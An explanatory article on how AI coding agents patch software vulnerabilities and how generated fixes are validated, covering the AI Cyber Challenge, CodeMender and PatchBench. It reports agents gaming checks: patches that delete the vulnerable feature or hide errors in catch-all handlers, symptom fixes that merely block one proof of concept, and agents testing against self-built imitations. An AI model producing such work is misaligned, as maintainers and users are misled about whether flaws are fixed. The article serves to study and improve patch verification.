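# Using AI to patch software vulnerabilities: how generated fixes are checked, and which models defenders should have

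## How a vulnerability is fixed and where AI comes in

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do something the program's owner did not intend, such as reading private data or taking control of a machine. A patch, or fix, is a change to the source code that aims to remove the flaw. Programmers used to write nearly all patches by hand. AI models now write them too, usually as coding agents, which are models with tools that let them read, edit, build and test code over many steps.

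Fixing a vulnerability takes more than writing a patch. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a vulnerability into discovery, proof that it is real, and repair. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, an essay by the security auditing firm SRLabs, adds the steps needed before anyone is safer. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, must agree with the report, merge a fix and release it. The people and products that depend on the project must then adopt that release.

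### From a report to a proof

In this invented example, a photo program stores each caption in its own small file. The first two bytes give the length of the caption, the caption follows, and some files have a date after it. Captions can be at most 1,000 bytes long. A function called `load` reads everything after the length field into a buffer (a block of memory just big enough to hold it) and records the length. A second function, `show`, displays that many bytes on the screen. The program never compares the length field with the amount of data actually present, so an attacker can make a file with ten bytes of caption and a length field of 5,000. `show` then reads 4,990 bytes past the end of the buffer and displays whatever the program kept in that part of memory, perhaps a password.

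People who find a vulnerability normally follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to the maintainers so that they can fix it before it becomes public. Keeping these reports private takes some work. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, tried taking security reports through GitHub but returned to the HackerOne platform in February 2026. One reason SRLabs lists is that notifications could leak the details.

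Agents can now find flaws and write the reports, which Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide that draws on work with security teams, describes as having become the easy part. Confirming, ranking and fixing the findings takes longer. Maintainers are seeing the effects. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects, describes serious findings reaching them mixed in with low-quality reports.

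Before anyone edits the code, someone has to reproduce the flaw. They do this with a proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability. In this example, the PoC is the file with the false length of 5,000. Opening it in an ordinary copy of the program may produce only gibberish, so developers build a test version with a sanitizer, a tool that reports an error as soon as the program reads memory it should not. Many PoCs come from fuzzing, running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects and had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025.

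How well agents reproduce flaws depends heavily on what they are given. In *CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, the agent gets the code and a written description of the flaw and has to build a PoC. When the benchmark came out, the best agents reproduced about 20% of the flaws. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that an answer counts only if it crashes the vulnerable version and leaves the patched one running, which rules out inputs that trigger some other bug. Agents have improved since. Shi and colleagues gave theirs no description, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, crashed the program in 67.9% of 920 cases. It seems, though, that the crash usually came from a different flaw than the one the testers had in mind.

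Both benchmarks supply a working copy of the program. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead started agents from a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The agents had to find the affected device's firmware, get it running and trigger the flaw. Five models each attempted 30 vulnerabilities, and 8 of the 150 attempts succeeded. In 45.3% of all runs, the agent worked on an imitation of the device or the flaw that it had built itself. A PoC that works on an imitation is not evidence that the real product is vulnerable. Stronger models have appeared since, so the success rate may well be out of date, but anyone who receives a PoC from an agent should still ask what it ran against.

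### Diagnosis and three possible patches

The sanitizer's report on the photo program points to `show`, where the program read too far. The root cause, the faulty logic that makes the vulnerability possible, is in `load`, which accepted a length without checking it. The root cause is harder to find in a real project. The median codebase in Shi and colleagues' collection has about 613,000 lines, and the median fix changes seven lines in one file.

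Agents can fail to edit those lines even after finding them. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, studied 24 flaws that an earlier repair system, PatchAgent, had failed to fix in ten tries each. For nine of them, PatchAgent never examined the right place. For another nine, it found the right line but edited something else. Their own system, Kumushi, first fuzzes the PoC for up to twelve hours to collect other inputs that crash the program. It records which functions run on the way to each crash, adds functions linked to them in the code's structure, and gives the model a ranked list of twenty functions to focus on. For the photo program, such a list would include `load` as well as `show`.

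The agent then works in a loop, which Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, set out step by step. It receives the source code, the PoC and the project's tests. It edits the code, rebuilds the program, runs the PoC again, runs the tests, and uses any failure to plan the next attempt. On 19 vulnerabilities in Java programs, Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Code repaired 16, and the best of the purpose-built systems repaired 13. Shi and colleagues report 87.1% for Codex with GPT-5.4 on their larger set when the agent had the PoC and the crash log in hand. "Repaired", in both studies, means that the patch stopped the PoC and passed functional tests. Patches of very different quality can do that, and for the photo program here are three:

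```
Root-cause fix,  in load:  if length > bytes_in_buffer,   refuse the file
Symptom fix,     in show:  if length > 1000,              show nothing
Over-strict fix, in load:  if length != bytes_in_buffer,  refuse the file
```

The root-cause fix rejects a file only when its length field specifies more data than the file holds. The symptom fix blocks the file in the report without rejecting legitimate captions, none of which exceed 1,000 bytes, but it leaves the root cause in place. A file with ten bytes of caption and a length field of 900 still exposes 890 bytes of memory, and any other function that uses the same number, such as one that prints captions, remains unprotected. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls this mistake "patch the exploit".

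The over-strict fix closes the hole completely, but it also rejects every file that has a date after the caption, because the buffer then holds more than the caption. Users who dated their photos can no longer open those captions. One team in Anthropic's guide named excessive restriction as its most common patch failure. Its fixes solved the security problem but broke connections that the service needed to work. Wheeler points out in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, that a patch can also introduce a new vulnerability. Wheeler thinks AI is especially good at repairs confined to one line or a few adjacent lines, once somebody has told it what to fix. The photo program needs that kind of repair, and two of its three patches are still wrong.

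### Checking the patch

Developers and researchers have seven main ways to tell such patches apart, here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it establishes | Which fixes get through |
|---|---|---|
| The code builds | The edit is valid code | All three |
| The PoC no longer works | The reported file does no harm | All three |
| Regression tests pass | Behaviour that the project already tested still works | All three |
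| Maintainers' tests pass | The patch does what the developers intended on inputs close to the flaw | Root-cause and symptom |
| Variants of the PoC fail too | Other harmful files do no harm either | Root-cause and over-strict |
| Behaviour on harmless inputs is unchanged | Valid files still give the right result | Root-cause and symptom |
| A person has reviewed the change | Somebody who knows the program accepts the reasoning | Root-cause only, if the reviewer is careful |

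Regression tests are the tests a project had before the patch. They let the over-strict fix through here because none of them included a dated caption. A maintainers' test is one that the developers add together with their own fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) uses such tests because they record what the fix was for. If the photo program's maintainers add a test in which a dated caption must still open, the over-strict fix fails. The symptom fix passes unless they also test a file with a false length below 1,000. A new flaw has no maintainers' test yet, so these tests serve mainly to judge agents on old flaws. As the nearest substitute, Anthropic's guide recommends writing a test that fails on the vulnerable code before writing the fix.

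Fuzzing can supply the variants by starting from the original PoC and producing other files that trigger the same error, probably including one with a length field of about 900. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests patches against such files and calls this security validation. Its semantic validation runs harmless inputs through the patched program and compares the results with those of a trusted reference fix. Agents' patches pass both checks much less often than they pass a test with a single PoC. In the photo example, either check alone would let a bad patch through, but only the root-cause fix passes both.

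Wang and colleagues compared Kumushi with Codex on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Replaying the PoC, running the tests and trying fuzzed variants did not distinguish the two systems. They then showed experts the patches for the 144 vulnerabilities where both systems had passed, without saying which system wrote each one. The experts preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated the rest equal. Experts can therefore see differences that automated checks miss, which is a reason to keep people in the process. Human review doesn't guarantee a good fix, though, since Wang and colleagues also note that even developers who know their code well frequently fix symptoms rather than causes.

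The AI companies have built much of this list into their products. In OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings*, the instructions for its Codex Security tool, the agent first writes the patch to a separate file without changing the working code. After a person has read and applied the patch, the agent reruns the PoC, looks for nearby ways around the fix and confirms that legitimate uses still work. In Anthropic's guide, a fresh agent attacks the patched program, and a human must still take responsibility for the patch. Google now attaches patches from its CodeMender agent to OSS-Fuzz reports for eligible C and C++ projects. According to Kilian and Ingram's *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass functional tests, and during the trial phase Google's engineers read it before the maintainers do.

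### Release, installation and access to models

A merged patch protects users only once it reaches the machines that run the program. The maintainers first publish a new version. Other products that include the photo program's code must then take the change from the original, or upstream, project and ship their own releases, which users have to install. An agent can prepare and test the change at each step, but people and release schedules largely set the pace. SRLabs recounts that in February 2026 a reader of a security mailing list looked up three flaws that Anthropic had given as examples of its model's findings, and that the fixes for two of them were not in any release at that point. With open-source software, the fix is public before most users have it, so an attacker can read it to learn where the flaw is. The time between a fix becoming public and users installing it is called the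 patch gap.

Who can use which model matters at every stage. A publicly available model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, is open to any customer, usually with safeguards that block or limit risky requests. A restricted model is available only to organisations that its developer selects. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but only vetted organisations can use it. Under verified access, which lies between these two, users who prove a legitimate security purpose get a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes one such scheme, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is another. The categories overlap, since security teams can also apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's programme. Some customers receive only a restricted model's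 output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product that returns findings and suggested patches from Mythos 5 without letting customers instruct the model directly. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use.

Anyone with software to defend needs a way to tell whether a generated fix is good, because all three patches to the photo program would have passed the three easiest checks. Another question is which models defenders should have, because an agent that can find a flaw and prove it is real would be just as useful to an attacker.

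## Repair systems that check their own patches: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and Google's CodeMender

The largest public test of systems that find and fix vulnerabilities on their own was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held in the summer of 2025. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had spent two years running the competition with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist had built a system that takes in a project's source code and returns PoCs and patches. The rules strictly prohibited human interaction during the final, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that finished second, so no engineer could throw out a bad patch before it was submitted. Because the systems had to judge their own work and people graded it afterwards, the contest gives some idea of what automatic checks miss.

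### How the contest scored a patch

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by the organisers and members of three finalist teams, describes the final in detail. Over about 143 hours, the systems received 53 challenges built from real open-source projects in C and Java, including curl, systemd and the network analyser Wireshark. Forty-eight counted towards the score. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in these 48, most of them written by hand so that models could not recall the fixes from their training data. In some challenges the flaw could be anywhere in the code, while in others it was in a recent change that the system received along with the code. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models.

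A system could earn up to 2 points for a PoC, up to 6 for a patch, and up to 1 for judging whether a warning from a code-scanning tool was real. These values fell over time, reaching half for a submission just before the deadline. The system could also submit "bundles", which grouped any PoC, patch or warning it judged to concern the same flaw. Each bundle could add or subtract up to 7 points.

To earn points in the AI Cyber Challenge, a patch had to preserve the program's functions and stop every team's proofs of concept for that flaw, including ones that the team that submitted the patch had never seen. People then assessed the patch by hand, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). These checks are stricter than those in most studies of generated patches.

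A wrong patch earned nothing and lowered the team's accuracy on that challenge, which reduced everything the team had scored there. The deduction was gentle, though. It came to 6% if half of the submissions were wrong and 13% if three in five were. Both figures fit a simple formula, in which *r* is the share of submissions that were correct:

```
deduction = (1 − r)^4
```

A team with 15 points on a challenge would lose 0.94 points if half its submissions were wrong, and almost nothing if one in ten were. Bundles were riskier, because one with a bad patch could lose a team 7 points instead of earning it 7. Eight of the 99 bundles in the final failed, seven because of the patch.

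So outside the bundles, a team could lose more points by being slow than by being wrong, and the results show this effect. The table's patch counts, which exclude duplicates, and its spending figures come from Zhang and colleagues. The number of correct patches comes from Kim and colleagues.

| Team | Patches counted | Correct | Spent on computing and models | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | $103,300 | 392.8 |
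| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | $31,800 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | $75,400 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | $57,800 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | $39,800 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | $7,800 | 9.6 |

The fourth-placed team submitted 46 wrong patches and still beat Shellphish, which submitted no wrong ones. A maintainer would probably rank Shellphish higher, since somebody has to read the 46. Penalties did decide second place, because Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before losing 16.3 in penalties and finishing 8.7 behind.

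The ranking is also a poor guide to how well each system could patch, because it depended heavily on which systems kept running. Compiling one Wireshark challenge took about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this stopped Trail of Bits and Theori partway through. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 vulnerabilities but got credit for only three patches, mostly because of a bug in the code that submitted them.

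### What the systems found and what it cost

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. DARPA first gave the number of planted vulnerabilities as 70 and later corrected it, so some papers, including the one by Xu and colleagues, still give rates of 77% and 61% for the same results.

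The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C projects and twelve in Java projects, with patches for 11. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java. The teams wrote three of them without a proof of concept. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities in ten projects, with patches for 12 of the 25. Neither count includes how many patches the projects' maintainers accepted.

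Patches took 45 minutes on average. DARPA reported a cost of about $152 per task, which the slides define as the cost of one success. A PoC, a patch, an assessed warning or a bundle each counted as a success, so a single flaw could produce several. Dividing a team's total spending by its number of correct patches gives about $3,300 per patch for Team Atlanta and $2,100 for Trail of Bits. These amounts are more than ten times DARPA's figure, though still low compared with the cost of many kinds of security work. They include the cost of finding the flaws and of searching code that had none.

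### How Atlantis made and chose its patches

Team Atlanta brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. Its system, Atlantis, sends every crash it finds to a separate patching module, along with the input that caused the crash and the name of the sanitizer that reported it.

The module first checks whether it has already fixed this flaw by running the new PoC against the patches it has produced so far. If one of them stops the PoC, Atlantis treats the crash as a duplicate. This is quick, and two PoCs that stop working after the same small fix usually share a cause. But the method depends on the earlier patch being good. A patch like the over-strict fix to the photo program, which refuses far too many files, could also block the PoC for an unrelated flaw, and Atlantis would then leave that flaw unpatched.

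A new flaw goes to four machines that run a mix of eight agents. Team Atlanta wrote six of these and took the other two, Aider and SWE-Agent, from open-source projects. The most successful was MultiRetrieval, which follows the usual loop of editing, rebuilding and retesting. After reading the crash log, the model requests pieces of code, which the agent finds by parsing the code, searching the text or fetching a whole file. The model then either requests more code or writes a patch. The agent stops after ten rounds of testing.

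The other agents are designed to differ. Martian finds the faulty function and writes the patch in separate steps, editing one function at a time. Vincent works out properties the project's code should preserve and uses them to guide the repair. Prism divides the work among several teams of agents so that no single conversation grows too long for the model.

Atlantis then takes the first patch that passes. Kim and colleagues considered having a model compare the candidates but decided against it because waiting for every agent could hang the whole system if one machine failed, and because the scoring rewarded speed. Before submission, the main machine rebuilds the program, reruns the PoC, and confirms that the patch changes only source files and doesn't modify the contest's own test programs. It also checks again for duplicates, since another patch may have fixed the same flaw in the meantime.

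None of these rules can detect a patch that deletes the vulnerable feature or wraps the failing code in a handler that hides every error. Kim and colleagues had seen agents do both, and their main defence was to include instructions in the agents' prompts not to do so.

In the final, 117 proofs of concept reached the patching module. The module removed duplicates and dropped two crashes in one project, which left 43 flaws. The team submitted 48 patches for these flaws. Of these patches, 42 passed the projects' tests and 31 earned points.

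Using many agents seems to have helped. In an internal trial on 22 flaws in C programs, MultiRetrieval missed two. Martian and another agent fixed one of those, and Aider, the simplest agent, fixed the other. In the final, MultiRetrieval produced 29 of the 42 patches that passed, but that comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of using a group, because MultiRetrieval attempted only 36 flaws and the team's logs don't identify the agent that wrote five patches.

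Buttercup, the system from Trail of Bits, has a much more orderly design. One agent finds the root cause, a second chooses a strategy, a third writes the patch, and a fourth studies any failure and advises on the next attempt. Buttercup tests patches against several PoCs from the start, whereas Atlantis's agents use one while drafting and more before submission. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models, believing that a cheaper model is good enough once the problem is split into small parts. Buttercup's patches were correct 79% of the time, close to Team Atlanta's 84%. Its total cost was well under half of Team Atlanta's, partly because Buttercup stopped scoring partway through.

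### Wrong patches that passed every automatic check

PatchBench (Shen et al.) cites Zhang and colleagues for the finding that between 16% and 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code were semantically wrong even though they could pass all automatic validation. The two ends of that range rest on different evidence.

The 38% comes from a laboratory experiment on the contest's 63 planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a working PoC and the crash report for each flaw. It had three runs per flaw, with up to three patches per run. Each patch had to build, stop the PoC and pass the project's functional tests. Two experts then read the patches that passed. Claude Code got a patch past the automatic checks for 53 flaws, and the experts rejected 20 of them. MultiRetrieval, taken out of Atlantis and run alone on the same model, did worse, with 26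 of 57 patches wrong. Claude Code's patches cost $119.53 in model fees and took a person-week to read.

The 16% comes from the contest, where 6 of Team Atlanta's 37 counted patches were wrong. Those six may not have passed every automatic check. Kim and colleagues report that exactly six of the team's submissions failed the projects' tests, and these may be the same ones. They also report that 11 patches passed the tests but earned no points. The organisers didn't disclose why, and some of the 11 may have been duplicates. The share of Atlantis patches that were wrong but passed the tests could therefore be lower than 16% or as high as 26%. The 38% figure is more certain, and it describes a model from early 2025.

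The mistakes resemble those in the photo program. Several flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, made the program loop forever, and agents capped the number of rounds without fixing the logic that caused the loop. A patch to an image library prevented the crash but gave pixels along the edges the wrong colours. Another patch, to a tool that unpacks archives, turned relative links between files into absolute ones when it only needed to check where the links led. One repair added a stray `break` statement that made part of an encoding routine unreachable. In Wireshark, agents confused the length stated in a packet with the length the program had verified, which is nearly the same as the photo program's flaw.

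All the finalists and both laboratory agents failed to fix seven flaws in Java projects, four of which were infinite loops. A program that hangs produces no clear report of where it went wrong, and most of the systems relied on such reports to decide where to look. To make up for this, Atlantis recorded what a stuck Java program was doing at 30 moments, but it still couldn't fix these four.

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 flaws, using versions current in February 2026. Team members read all 630 resulting patches. The best combinations fixed about 45 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. About a fifth of the best combinations' patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong, compared with two fifths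 for the weakest combination. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

They sorted the 145 wrong patches by type, sometimes placing one patch under several headings:

| What was wrong | Times found |
|---|---|
| The patch changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| It treated the symptom and left the root cause | 38 |
| It added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
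| It relied on a function or type that it should not have trusted | 15 |
| It chose the wrong kind of defence | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about whether it was wrong | 4 |

Patches in the largest group may well have fixed the vulnerability, but they broke something else that the projects' tests did not cover. Running more attacks against these patches would not reveal the problem.

Team Atlanta also tested a step that Atlantis had skipped, which was to have a model compare patches from several agents and pick the one most likely to be correct. All the patches had passed the automatic checks. On the flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, the model's choices matched or beat the best single agent, probably because a clumsy patch is easier to recognise next to a clean one. Using more than three candidates brought no reliable gain. The model can't help when every candidate is wrong, and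 the experiment gives no evidence that people can stop reviewing the patches. Still, for defenders without a contest deadline, generating two extra patches is a useful precaution that takes little extra work.

### Fixed pipelines, agents and their costs

Atlantis let several of its agents choose their next steps, while Buttercup kept its models to a fixed sequence. Xu and colleagues compared such designs more directly by rebuilding three kinds of repair system within one framework and adding Claude Code as an example of a general-purpose agent. They tested them on the 19 Java flaws mentioned earlier, all of which come from the contest.

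Their fixed pipeline always looks up the functions named in the crash report, puts them into a prompt, asks the model for corrected versions, and tests the result. If the patch fails, the pipeline repeats these steps with the error message added to the prompt. Such a system is fast, cheap and easy to debug, but it can't search elsewhere in the code. In the photo program, `load` has already finished by the time `show` crashes, so the crash report would probably not mention `load`, and the pipeline would never show the model the function that needs fixing.

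A single agent can trace the length back from `show` to wherever it was set. It chooses whether to search, edit or test, and can change its plan when a test fails, but this uses more of the model's time. Splitting the work among several agents helped with a wider range of flaws. However, it cost considerably more, and the agents were more likely to stray from the problem on complex tasks. The multi-agent designs did not consistently beat a good single agent.

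Claude Code repaired the most flaws and was the least likely to get stuck in a loop. The specialised systems were faster and used far fewer tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. Some of them also fixed flaws that Claude Code missed.

Claude Code's lead of 16 to 13 is small for a test of 19 flaws. Claude Code runs on Anthropic's models, while the best specialised system used OpenAI's GPT-5, so the agent's design may not explain the whole gap. Every system also received the code change that introduced the flaw, a large hint that a maintainer with an old bug may not have.

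Xu and colleagues conclude that a repair system's design and the number of attempts matter more than the model alone. In Team Atlanta's 2026 experiment, however, changing the model made more difference than changing the agent software. The two results are compatible because Team Atlanta compared four general coding agents that all work in much the same way, whereas Xu and colleagues compared a rigid pipeline with systems that can explore. Once a team has an agent that can search the code and test its own edits, a better model will probably help more than different agent software.

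### CodeMender

Google DeepMind announced its own repair agent, CodeMender, two months after the contest. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes the agent, which is built on the company's Gemini Deep Think models, as early research. It repairs flaws in existing code and has more ways of examining a program than most of the agents above. Briefly's *Google DeepMind Introduces CodeMender, an AI Agent for Automated Code Repair* lists static analysis (studying code without running it), dynamic analysis (observing code as it runs), fuzzing, and symbolic solvers. A symbolic solver treats the conditions in a program as equations and finds inputs that satisfy them. For the photo program, it could calculate a length that gets past the symptom fix instead of finding one by chance.

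CodeMender checks its patches in two ways that go beyond replaying a PoC. It compares the program's behaviour before and after the change, and a separate critic model reviews the differences between the old and new code. If the critic finds that the patch has broken something, the agent revises the patch. These checks target the most common fault in Team Atlanta's list, changes to normal behaviour. In the photo program, the comparison would expose the over-strict fix, but catching the symptom fix requires the critic or the fuzzer to find that a false length of 900 still works.

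During this research phase, human researchers reviewed CodeMender's patches before they went to the open-source projects, as TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* reports, and Google planned a wider release once it had confirmed that the tool was reliable. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes, some of them to projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code, according to a CSO Online story reproduced in APH Networks' *Google DeepMind launches an AI agent to fix code vulnerabilities automatically*. This shows that the agent can produce patches worth sending to real projects, but the count doesn't measure its accuracy because it leaves out the patches that Google's reviewers discarded. Comparing CodeMender with the contest systems would require data on those patches too.

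Google released CodeMender more widely in July 2026. *Google launches CodeMender to scan & fix vulnerabilities* (Tarre, 2026) describes a preview version that Google runs as a managed service for business customers. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the product combines a language model with prompts, skills and control software from Google DeepMind. It now searches for flaws as well as fixing them. To check whether a suspected flaw is real, it builds and runs PoCs in a sandbox, an isolated environment under the customer's control.

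CodeMender still uses a model to judge its patches, and a model can't guarantee that they are right. Some of the contest systems also had models assess their patches, and wrong ones still got through. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* goes too far in describing this judge as a way to guarantee that changes follow an organisation's rules and don't break its core business logic.

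Google also leaves the final decision to a person rather than the judge. The product delivers each fix as a proposed change, and Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says that developers review, approve and apply it. In 2025, security researchers reviewed CodeMender's patches and could reject them before any outside project saw them. Google's engineers still do this for the OSS-Fuzz trial, but business customers have to review the patches themselves.

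## PatchBench: testing patches on more than one input

In 2025, stopping a single PoC was still a hard test for a repair agent. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs and counted a patch as a success if the program compiled and the original PoC no longer triggered the sanitizer. The best agent succeeded on 34.0% of them. A year later, Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger version of SEC-bench with 300 tasks, and it passed 97.3%.

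Models had improved, but the Maryland team had two doubts about this score. The vulnerabilities and the developers' fixes were public, so the models might have memorised the answers during training. The agents might also have been fixing symptoms rather than the underlying bugs, since they only had to block one input to pass. The team looked for both problems in the SEC-bench patches, then built PatchBench to make these shortcuts fail and released it in September 2026.

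Meta had already tried stricter checks with AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities that it released in April 2025. Its tests fuzz each patched program for ten minutes, then compare the program's internal state, such as the values of its variables, with that of a copy containing the developers' fix. In a trial on 113 of the simpler flaws, patches from several models stopped the original PoC about 60% of the time, but only 5% to 11% of the flaws got a patch that passed every check.

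Security experts also read 44 of the patches that had survived the fuzzing. They rejected all 32 that failed the comparison of internal state and 7 of the 12 that passed it. Shen and colleagues object that this comparison could reject good patches, because two correct programs can reach the same result in different ways. That worry is reasonable, but in Meta's small sample the comparison's only mistakes were passing the 7 patches that the experts rejected.

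### Memorised patches

Shen and colleagues devised a similarity score called DiffBLEU to measure how closely the agents' patches resembled the developers' own. It builds on BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short sequences of words in one text also appear in another.

```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU of the edits
         + 0.3 × BLEU of the edits, with programming keywords counting more
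         + 0.2 × match in code structure around the edits
         + 0.2 × match in data flow around the edits
```

Each of the four measures runs from 0 to 1. The two BLEU terms compare the changed lines after removing comments and replacing numbers and strings with placeholders. They keep added and removed lines separate, since adding a check and deleting it are opposite edits. The structure term compares nearby branches and loops, and the data-flow term compares which variables feed into which. An exact copy of the developers' edits gets 0.6 from the BLEU terms alone.

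The team treated any patch scoring above 0.75 as memorised. They chose this threshold using three security researchers' judgements of how similar 100 patches were to the developers' versions, then tested it on 100 others. The researchers had judged every patch above the threshold to be substantially similar, but only 1.1% of those below it. In one such match, a Codex patch to the image library OpenEXR adds the same boundary check as the developers' patch, in the same place and with the same return value. It differs only in a comment, the wording of an error message and one extra change to a loop.

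Shen and colleagues then tested three models in two settings. In one, the model received the faulty piece of code and wrote a patch without running anything. In the other, it worked as an agent that had the whole codebase, the sanitizer's report and the PoC, and could test its patches.

| Model and agent software | Above 0.75, model alone | Above 0.75, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
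| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

The team suggests that because agents see more of the surrounding code, the model may reproduce more of what it saw in training. The scores could also have arisen without memorization, because an agent that can test its work should find the right fix more often, and correct fixes to small flaws tend to look alike. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and the companies do not publish their training data.

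Lee and colleagues had tried a different test, comparing how two older models did on 15 flaws from before their training data ended and 15 from after. They found no significant difference, but 30 flaws are too few to rule one out. A high similarity score also doesn't show that a patch works. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that one wrong variable name can make a patch useless even if it looks almost identical to the correct one.

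Memorisation probably explains only part of the 97.3%. Even if Codex copied every patch above the threshold, and would have failed all of those tasks without copying, it would still have passed about 75%.

### Fixes at the point of the crash

When a program crashes, the sanitizer prints the crash stack, a list of the functions that were running at that moment. The function with the root cause may be missing from the list because it had already finished, like `load` in the photo program.

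Of the patches that Codex wrote for SEC-bench, 81% changed a function on the crash stack. The developers' own fixes did too in about two thirds of the tasks, so this isn't alarming in itself. In the other 92 tasks, the developers fixed the bug elsewhere, but 64% of Codex's patches still changed functions on the crash stack, and these patches stopped the PoC.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the problem with CVE-2022-1276, a vulnerability in mruby, a lightweight version of the Ruby programming language. OSV's public database entry, *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), rates its severity at 8.4 and warns that attackers might be able to run their own code.

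mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out. Both must follow the same rule for passing arguments, the values that a program hands to a function. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array, which is a list of values, and puts that array in a single slot. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to decide which arrangement to read.

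The flaw affected assignments that replace part of a string. These take two extra arguments, a keyword slot and the new value, so the compiler should have started packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but it started at 14.

```
Compiler:         13 arguments + 2 extra = 15, but 13 is below 14: no packing
Virtual machine:  15 arguments, so treat the first slot as a packed array
Result:           an ordinary value is read as if it were an array
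```

The virtual machine then reads memory it should not, and the program crashes. By then the compiler has finished, so the faulty function isn't on the crash stack.

The developers corrected the packing rule in the compiler. In their note on the change to *codegen.c*, they explain that two more arguments are still to come at that point. The agent left the compiler unchanged and instead added a check to the virtual machine, where the crash happened, that the first slot holds an array.

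This check stops the PoC, but other parts of the virtual machine read arguments without such a check. Replacing part of an array instead of a string, for example, still makes mruby read memory it should not. Also, if the first of the 13 arguments is an array, the virtual machine passes the check, unpacks that array as if it were the full list of arguments, and continues with the wrong values. This does not cause a crash, so even a large collection of crashing inputs would not expose the error.

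### Building 213 new tasks

PatchBench consists entirely of vulnerabilities whose developers made their fix away from the crash stack. Shen and colleagues took them from ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 reproducible flaws that Meta had also used. They then applied a second filter. For each flaw, they recorded which functions were running when the PoC first reached the place that the developers later fixed, and compared this list with the crash stack:

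```
overlap = functions on both lists / functions on either list
```

They kept a flaw only if the overlap was one half or less. Suppose the photo program's `main` function calls `load` and later `show`. One list would contain `main` and `load`, and the other `main` and `show`. The lists share one of three functions, an overlap of one third, so this flaw would qualify.

To make memorised fixes useless, the team next reversed each developer fix and applied the reversed edit to a newer version of the same project, which put the flaw back. They searched the project's history for the latest version in which the program compiled, the PoC caused the same error and the original fix still worked.

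Because the original fix still worked, a model could have reproduced it from memory. The team therefore rewrote the surrounding code without changing what it did. They renamed variables, restructured loops, swapped blocks of code and inserted distracting lines. They also made larger changes, such as moving a condition into a new function.

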